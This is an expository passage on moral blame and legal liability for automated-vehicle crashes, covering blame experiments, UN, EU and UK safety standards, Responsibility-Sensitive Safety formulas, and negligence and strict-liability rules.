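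Many experiments on unavoidable harm use dilemmas, in which somebody will be hurt whatever the driver does. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), another vehicle rams a car on a cliff road. The car cannot brake in time, so it must either hit two pedestrians or go over the cliff with its driver. Such dilemmas can show which choice people accept, but they are less useful for testing whether people blame a driver when no choice would have helped, because the driver still has a choice to make.

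Awad and Levine's third study allows a rough comparison. In their first study, a standby driver wrongly took over from a main driver who was going to hit nobody, and killed one pedestrian. This mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating. In the dilemma version, the standby driver steered away from one pedestrian and killed five others, which added only 12 points. The second mistake caused four extra deaths and the first caused one, so a measure based on excess harm would rank the second as worse. People may be much more lenient once some harm is unavoidable, although other differences between the two questionnaires could also have contributed to the gap.

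### Do people judge humans and machines by the same standard?

When only one driver made a mistake, Awad and Levine found no reliable difference between blame for humans and blame for machines. When a human and a machine shared control and both failed to swerve, the machine was blamed less. In the first study, two machines sharing a car received about 68 points of blame each, but a machine sharing with a human received only 57 as the main driver and 53 as the standby. Humans received between 73 and 78 whether their partner was a human or a machine.

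The size of this gap varied widely across the five studies:

| Study | People in the analysis | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Written stories | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. Dilemmas | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. The same, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion, and its estimate is small (95% interval roughly 1 to 4 points). The direction of the effect is well supported, but anyone who cites only the early studies will exaggerate its size.

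Franklin and colleagues found the opposite bias. Their participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. This effect was also small. The published test statistics imply that the type of situation explained about 28% of the variation in blame, and the type of driver about 2%.

The participants also rated the same situations as harder for a machine, and thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. If they had applied the same standard of avoidability to both, they should have blamed the machine less. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may demand better driving from a machine before they let it drive them, but did not test this.

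Other results are just as mixed. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes a 2021 study of partly automated cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. In the third, blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less, as if there were a limited amount of blame to share, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility have no such limit.

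The way researchers ask the question may explain some of the disagreement. Awad and Levine's participants rated both the human and the machine side, while Franklin and colleagues' participants rated a single driver. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people may judge two parties differently when they rate them together, and that they may blame the only party a story offers because no other is available. Neither design alone is enough to establish a general bias for or against machines.

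### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the same choice more harshly when it ends badly. It differs from hindsight bias, which Kamin and Rachlinski found in their flood study. A division of risk based only on the policy avoids outcome bias. For example, the delivery robot has the same excess risk whether it loses a parcel or delivers it.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey had participants read about medical decisions and gambles. Participants knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked whether the result should count said it should not.

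Evidence about driverless cars is thinner. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants read about crashes between vehicles and pedestrians and divided the blame among the vehicle, its user, its manufacturer, the pedestrian and the government. Participants generally did not assign more blame for severe crashes than for minor ones, except to the government. This is some evidence against a strong effect of severity, but every story ended in a crash, so the study did not test whether people would have criticised the same driving if the vehicle had missed the pedestrian. A direct test would tell all participants about the same car passing a school at the same speed, and tell only half of them that a child ran out.

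### Mistakes, or duties that the formulas omit?

Some of these judgements look like errors. If no available action would have prevented a crash, blaming the driver gives nobody a reason to drive differently. Such errors could also do harm if they affect verdicts. Awad and Levine worry that juries will excuse a manufacturer whenever a human also made a mistake, leaving it with too little reason to improve the car. Iyad Rahwan, one of their co-authors, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that top-down regulation might be needed to correct this. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for such a large conclusion, although even a small bias could change the verdict in a close case.

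Another possibility is that people are judging whether someone met a duty rather than whether they could have changed the outcome. Awad and colleagues suggest in their preprint that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility just by getting into a driverless car. A person who agrees to supervise a partly automated car has a clearer duty. If that person stopped paying attention ten minutes before the crash, being unable to react in the final second is little defence. Meier and colleagues' results fit this account, because a driver can break a norm without affecting the outcome, like the driver in the earlier example who ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision.

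Thinking worse of a driver after a crash can also be rational if the story leaves out how the driver usually behaves. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and hit someone on one trip in 100,000, while the other half are careless and hit someone on ten trips in 100,000. A crash raises the chance that the driver is careless from 50% to 10 in 11, or about 91%. The crash is evidence about the driver's policy, even though it does not make that policy any worse.

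This last defence does not apply to Baron and Hershey's participants, who already had the relevant information and were rating the quality of someone's thinking. Their judgements are hard to explain except as a mistake. The duty account is more plausible for passengers and supervisors, but ratings of "blame" cannot confirm it, because one person may use the word to mean bad driving and another to mean an obligation to pay. Researchers could separate these meanings by asking how good the decision was, who broke a duty and who should compensate the victim. If the outcome changed only the answer about compensation, they would not need to call its effect a bias.

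### The limits of imagined cases

Vignettes usually give participants facts that a real inquiry would have to establish. Participants learn that swerving would have killed nobody, whereas people who discuss the Santa Monica collision disagree about whether a careful driver would have hit the child. Gerstenberg and colleagues used films partly because a written story has to spell out what would have happened otherwise, so researchers cannot tell whether participants would have thought of it themselves. Films of driving could test the same thing, but viewers would find a pedestrian's movements harder to predict than a billiard ball's.

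The participants also had little at stake. Awad and Levine paid people 50 cents for the first study and 30 cents for the second. A juror, by contrast, hears evidence from both sides, discusses it with others and helps to decide whether somebody pays real damages. Awad and Levine argue that imagined cases are more reliable when people judge others than when they predict their own behaviour, but they acknowledge that emotional details and press coverage could change the public's reaction. Franklin and colleagues expect news reports and conversation to magnify small differences in blame.

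Attitudes may also have changed since the best-known studies. Awad and Levine collected the data for their first two studies in 2017, when very few people had ridden in a driverless car. They ask whether the pattern will last once people are used to these cars.

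## Safety standards and liability rules

Safety standards specify how well a driverless car must drive, mostly before it reaches the road, and liability rules specify who pays if it hurts someone. A company that builds these cars needs to know both in advance. Most of these standards and rules compare the car with an alternative, such as a careful human driver or a better design, and the choice of alternative determines which crashes the company is held responsible for.

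### The competent and careful driver on the motorway

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and hand control back to a person when the system reaches its limits. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The amended text, as copied on the car-industry information site MarkLines, requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, without endangering the car's occupants or anyone else.

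Nobody could build a system that met that requirement literally, so the regulation also has a more practical standard. Where it sets no specific test, the 2021 text on the legal database Lexploria requires the system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The system must also cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models, the careful-driver model and the fuzzy safety model, to identify the preventable cases in three types of motorway event. The two models gave very different results in Solin's tests, so a crash can be preventable under only one of them.

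ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), usually called ISO 34502, offers developers a procedure based on the same idea, as guidance rather than law. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British edition, restricts the procedure to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse and cybersecurity. Developers first work out which situations are reasonably foreseeable, and then which of those a careful driver could get through without crashing. The car has to avoid a crash in all the foreseeable situations where a careful driver could. If a crash is foreseeable but not preventable, the aim is to make it less severe.

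Suppose a lorry drops a tyre 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 110 km/h. Lost tyres are foreseeable, but the driver in the Japanese careful-driver model would travel 35 metres before starting to brake, so the crash counts as unpreventable under the test. If the car had been 110 metres behind the lorry, the same driver could have stopped. Developers who apply the test therefore need to ask whether the car should have been following so closely.

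### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes three standards that the Law Commissions, the government's advisers on law reform, had considered. Each would let a car pass despite a different sort of crash:

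| Proposed standard | Crashes that a passing car could still have |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | Those that a careful driver would also have |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | Those that begin with someone else's mistake, even if easy to avoid |
| Safer overall than the average driver | Those that any sober driver would avoid, if the total is low enough |

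The draft adopts the first standard. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The Department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that demanding one could delay cars that would make the roads safer.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, but people in the government's workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition of a careful driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is well above the level needed to pass a driving test.

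The British draft sets out ten principles of careful driving. One is to predict hazards as well as respond to them, which would cover the car's speed before a child appears. Another requires that any human drivers used for comparison be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and drive in comparable places. This would exclude drunk drivers, whose crashes make ordinary crash rates easy to beat.

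The draft contains no numerical target. The Department for Transport argues that trials will be too small to test one, that crash rates vary between roads, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. Those are good reasons not to rely on a number alone, but without one, much will depend on the assessor's judgement. The consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

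### Europe's human and machine baselines

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under that definition, an automated vehicle only has to match ordinary manual driving. The manufacturer must also set its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful drivers' performance and the state of the art. ETSC, a road-safety group, argued in its comments on the draft that public authorities should set the acceptable level of risk and tighten it over time.

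For vehicles that cut in, the regulation is much stricter. The car must avoid a collision if:

time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

The formula assumes that the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and allows 0.25 seconds for it to react and build up braking force. At a relative speed of 50 km/h, the car must avoid any collision that is more than 1.41 seconds away. The Japanese careful driver would need about 2.4 seconds. The two times are measured from slightly different moments, but the formula's baseline is clearly a machine's reaction time. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

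If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the regulation assumes much gentler braking and the threshold rises to 3.05 seconds. Gentle braking protects those passengers from falls, but the vehicle may hit cars it could have avoided by braking harder. The regulation takes the operator's decision to carry standing passengers as given.

Under the EU's rules, a car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact with a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle. A car that slowed from 50 to 30 km/h would pass. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed from about 27 to just under 10 km/h, so it might narrowly have failed had the rules applied there, although it hit the child at a much lower speed than 30 km/h. The regulation also requires cars to drive at safe speeds and anticipate hidden pedestrians, but it gives no figures for either.

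The rule is different in car parks, where the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that parks itself to avoid every collision with anything in or crossing its path in the direction of travel. This is realistic because the car may go no faster than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit where the car park requires it. Under the braking figures from the cut-in formula, a car travelling at about 23 km/h can stop within 5 metres. Few people mind if a car drives slowly through a car park, so the allowed policies can include very slow ones, and the unavoidable risk is close to zero.

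Self-parking is also the first use for which the EU is lifting its limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) covers the approval of self-parking cars in unlimited numbers.

### The UN's global rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two broader texts on automated driving. One of them, UN Regulation 185, applies the competent-and-careful standard well beyond motorway lane-keeping. The official notice (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect about a month after approval. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the countries object.

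The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should start the process of adopting some or all of the regulation, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

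Both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a *safety case* (a structured argument that the system is safe). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that Japan's representative described the drafts this way at a meeting in March 2026. The approach allows for systems and streets that no fixed test could anticipate. But the manufacturer then proposes the baseline, which a fixed test would have set in advance, and the regulator has to notice if it is too lenient.

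The definition of a road user is also still open. In May 2026, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A computer can follow an instruction to be careful only if the instruction is precise. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, tries to define careful driving precisely. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has five rules: a car should keep a safe distance from the one in front, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, take care where its view is limited, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

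The safe following distance is:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. (If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 km/h. If the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared, then:

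safe distance = 8.3 + 0.3 + 39.0 − 17.4 = 30.2 metres

For comparison, the 2021 text of Regulation 157 requires a gap of 26.7 metres at that speed.

If the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, a rear car that follows the rule will stop just before touching it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this reasoning to other manoeuvres and conclude that a car obeying RSS never causes a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every driver obeyed it. The proof is sound, but it depends on the assumed braking limits and the definition of "cause".

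If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 33.7 metres. A rear car that kept the original 30.2 metres could hit it at about 19 km/h without breaking the rule. A cautious engineer might set B at 10 and b at 3, but the safe distance would be 47 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. An optimistic engineer who left B at 8 and set b at 6 would get 17 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that slopes and changes in road grip make the true limits hard to know.

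The other difficulty is that RSS treats a car as causing a crash only if it broke one of the rules. The front car may brake as hard as B at any moment, so a car that often brakes hard for no good reason still obeys the rule on following distance. RSS attributes the resulting crashes to drivers who followed too closely, as an at-fault count would.

The fifth rule requires a car to avoid crashes that others start, but it applies mainly once the danger is apparent. Where pedestrians may be hidden, the car's permitted speed depends on the pedestrian speed assumed in the model. A car may pass a row of parked vehicles much faster if that assumed speed is a walking pace than if it is a child's running speed.

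IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users' behaviour that any safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It presents RSS as one example of such a model but does not set values for the assumptions. So two companies could follow the standard while one kept a 17-metre gap and the other a 47-metre gap. Regulators could at least see the difference if companies had to publish their values.

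### Limits on excess risk and on total risk

Careful-driver standards roughly limit excess risk, because they leave out the crashes that the baseline driver would also have had. A limit on total risk counts every crash. A footnote in the EU's regulation gives an indicative limit on total risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is one per 200 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen put the average for all driving in the UK at one death per 192 million miles.

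A limit on total risk protects the public whatever causes the danger, and a company can't weaken it by choosing a lenient baseline. But a bad driver on quiet roads may meet this limit while an excellent driver in a difficult city exceeds it. A limit on excess risk treats those two drivers more fairly, but it doesn't protect against dangers included in the baseline.

A third approach requires automation to lower overall harm. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving called this a *positive balance of risks*. It held that governments should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, and that in that case the risks technology cannot remove are acceptable. Koopman and Widen think a positive balance is necessary but not enough. A survey they cite found that people would tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but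 that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. In Pennsylvania, death rates per mile differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a company could appear to reach the four- or fivefold improvement just by choosing safer roads.

A fall in overall risk can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a fleet that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The British draft has a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and a European Commission ethics report recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before.

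### A good driver on a bad road

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle along a mountain road with blind bends, where people walk in the dark. For every million trips, 12 people would be seriously injured under the best possible driving policy, 12.5 under the shuttle's policy, and 15 with a careful human driver. The shuttle's excess risk is only 0.5 serious injuries per million trips, and it would injure 2.5 fewer people than the careful human.

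Now suppose that each trip carries one passenger. Without the shuttle, half the passengers would drive along the same road, with 15 serious injuries per million trips, and half would take a train, with one. Introducing the shuttle would raise the average from 8 serious injuries per million trips to 12.5, even though it drives better than the drivers it replaces.

| Choices included in the comparison | Lowest achievable injuries | Excess from running the shuttle |
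|---|---|---|
| Only ways of driving the shuttle | 12 | 0.5 |
| Also not running it | 8 | 4.5 |

Of the 4.5 extra injuries, 0.5 come from how the shuttle drives and 4 from the decision to run it there. Better software cannot remove those 4. The shuttle would reduce injuries only if more than 82% of its passengers would otherwise have driven.

The service might still be worthwhile, perhaps because it would let people who cannot drive reach a hospital. But someone should weigh that benefit against the injuries, and a test of the shuttle's driving does not cover that decision.

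The EU's approval rules compare the shuttle with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, and it would pass. The rules exclude the choice of destination from the driving task and let the manufacturer decide which conditions the vehicle is designed for. But member states can still regulate where such vehicles operate, so a national or local authority could refuse the service.

Britain's second statutory aim compares the roads with what they would otherwise have been, so it seems to fit the problem exactly. But the Department for Transport expects vehicles that drive carefully enough to meet the first aim to achieve the second as well, and the shuttle meets only the first. The government must review the whole fleet's performance every year, but a few extra injuries on one mountain road would hardly affect national figures. A better safeguard would be to ask, before approving a service,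 how its passengers would otherwise travel.

### Negligence, defective design and strict liability

A person injured in a crash might claim that somebody was negligent. Koopman and Widen define negligence as failing to take the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. They want regulators to hold a "computer driver" to this standard even if its overall crash record is good. A court could then ask, without examining any code, whether a prudent person would have slowed down outside the school. The standard is familiar and treats victims alike whether a person or a machine hit them. But a machine can sometimes do much better than a prudent person at little cost, and the standard does not require it to.

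A design defect claim is closer to a comparison between policies. In many US states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design, which serves as the baseline policy, would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The claimant also has to show that the defect caused their injury.

Those two requirements correspond to excess risk and to the avoidability of one failure, and a claimant could satisfy either without the other. For example, removing Uber's one-second delay in emergency braking would probably have made the Tempe crash less severe, but it would also have caused more violent braking for false alarms. To decide whether the design was defective, a court would have to consider both effects and whether Uber could have reduced the false alarms another way. This approach encourages companies to look for better designs, but it can require expensive experts, who with hindsight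 can usually find some change that would have prevented one crash.

Under *strict liability*, the operator pays for the harm its vehicle causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Germany applies a form of this to the keeper of any car, with an exception for extraordinary outside events. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, but the victim does not have to wait for the outcome.

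Strict liability also affects whether an operator deploys at all. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argued that negligence rules encourage people to take care but do not make them consider how much of a risky activity to do. If each serious injury on the mountain road costs €200,000, a strictly liable operator would pay an average of €2.50 per trip. If courts could measure the excess risk exactly and charged only for that, the operator would pay 10 cents. At €2.50, the operator might choose another road.

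The main objection to strict liability is that companies must pay for crashes they could not have prevented, which may keep safer vehicles off the road. If the shuttle's fares rose by €2.50 and its passengers drove themselves instead, injuries would increase. The objection is much weaker if human drivers face the same rule, since the safer vehicle would then have lower liability costs.

### European product rules and a Florida verdict

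The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but must normally prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but a claim over a car crash still fails if the car drove as safely as people could reasonably expect.

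In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla, whose Autopilot system was in use. The car had gone through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

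Awad and Levine had worried that juries would excuse the manufacturer whenever a human also made a mistake. This jury didn't excuse it, although one case is little evidence about juries in general. The jury's percentages had to add up to 100, so it divided responsibility as the Shapley value does, but without a formula. Because Autopilot requires supervision, the verdict doesn't settle how courts should treat a car with nobody inside. The Cruise accident might have led to a ruling on that, but the company settled with the woman its car had dragged.

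### Who should prove that a crash was avoidable?

A person who sues normally has to prove that their account is more likely true than not. To show that a driverless car could have avoided a crash, they may need its sensor recordings, its software and a simulator that can run both, all of which the company holds. Koopman suggests giving companies no credit for precautions they do not mention, since they presumably give the most favourable version of events. In the Florida case, Tesla said it did not have important crash data, but the victims' expert then recovered it from the car's computer.

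Better access to data solves only part of the problem. Given the delivery robot's failure rates, the chance that route B would have saved a parcel lost in a storm is between 67% and 100%. The whole range is above 50%, so the customer should win regardless of who has the burden of proof. For a parcel lost on a calm day, the range is 0% to 100%, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. More recordings might narrow the range, but they cannot directly show what would have happened on the other route.

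The EU's directive keeps the burden of proof on the injured person but lightens it. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

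Disclosure helps only if the car recorded the relevant data. The EU's approval rules require a driverless car to log events such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with the time, place, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The required data do not include camera images or the objects the software detected. Such a log might show when the car began to brake for a child, but not whether it had detected the other children on the pavement.

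Requiring a company to prove that each crash was unavoidable would give it a strong reason to keep better records. It would also come close to strict liability, because even a careful company with complete records might be unable to prove what would have happened under a different policy. If lawmakers want that result, strict liability would be simpler, and courts wouldn't have to decide between competing simulations.

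If the law continues to require a defect or negligence, it would be fairer to divide the burden of proof according to what records can establish. The company would have to prove how fast its car was going, what it had detected and what its software could have done. If the company could not produce a recording it should have kept, the court would presume the crash was avoidable. The recording would need to begin well before the hazard appeared, because a clip that starts when a child steps out leaves out the car's decision about how fast to approach.
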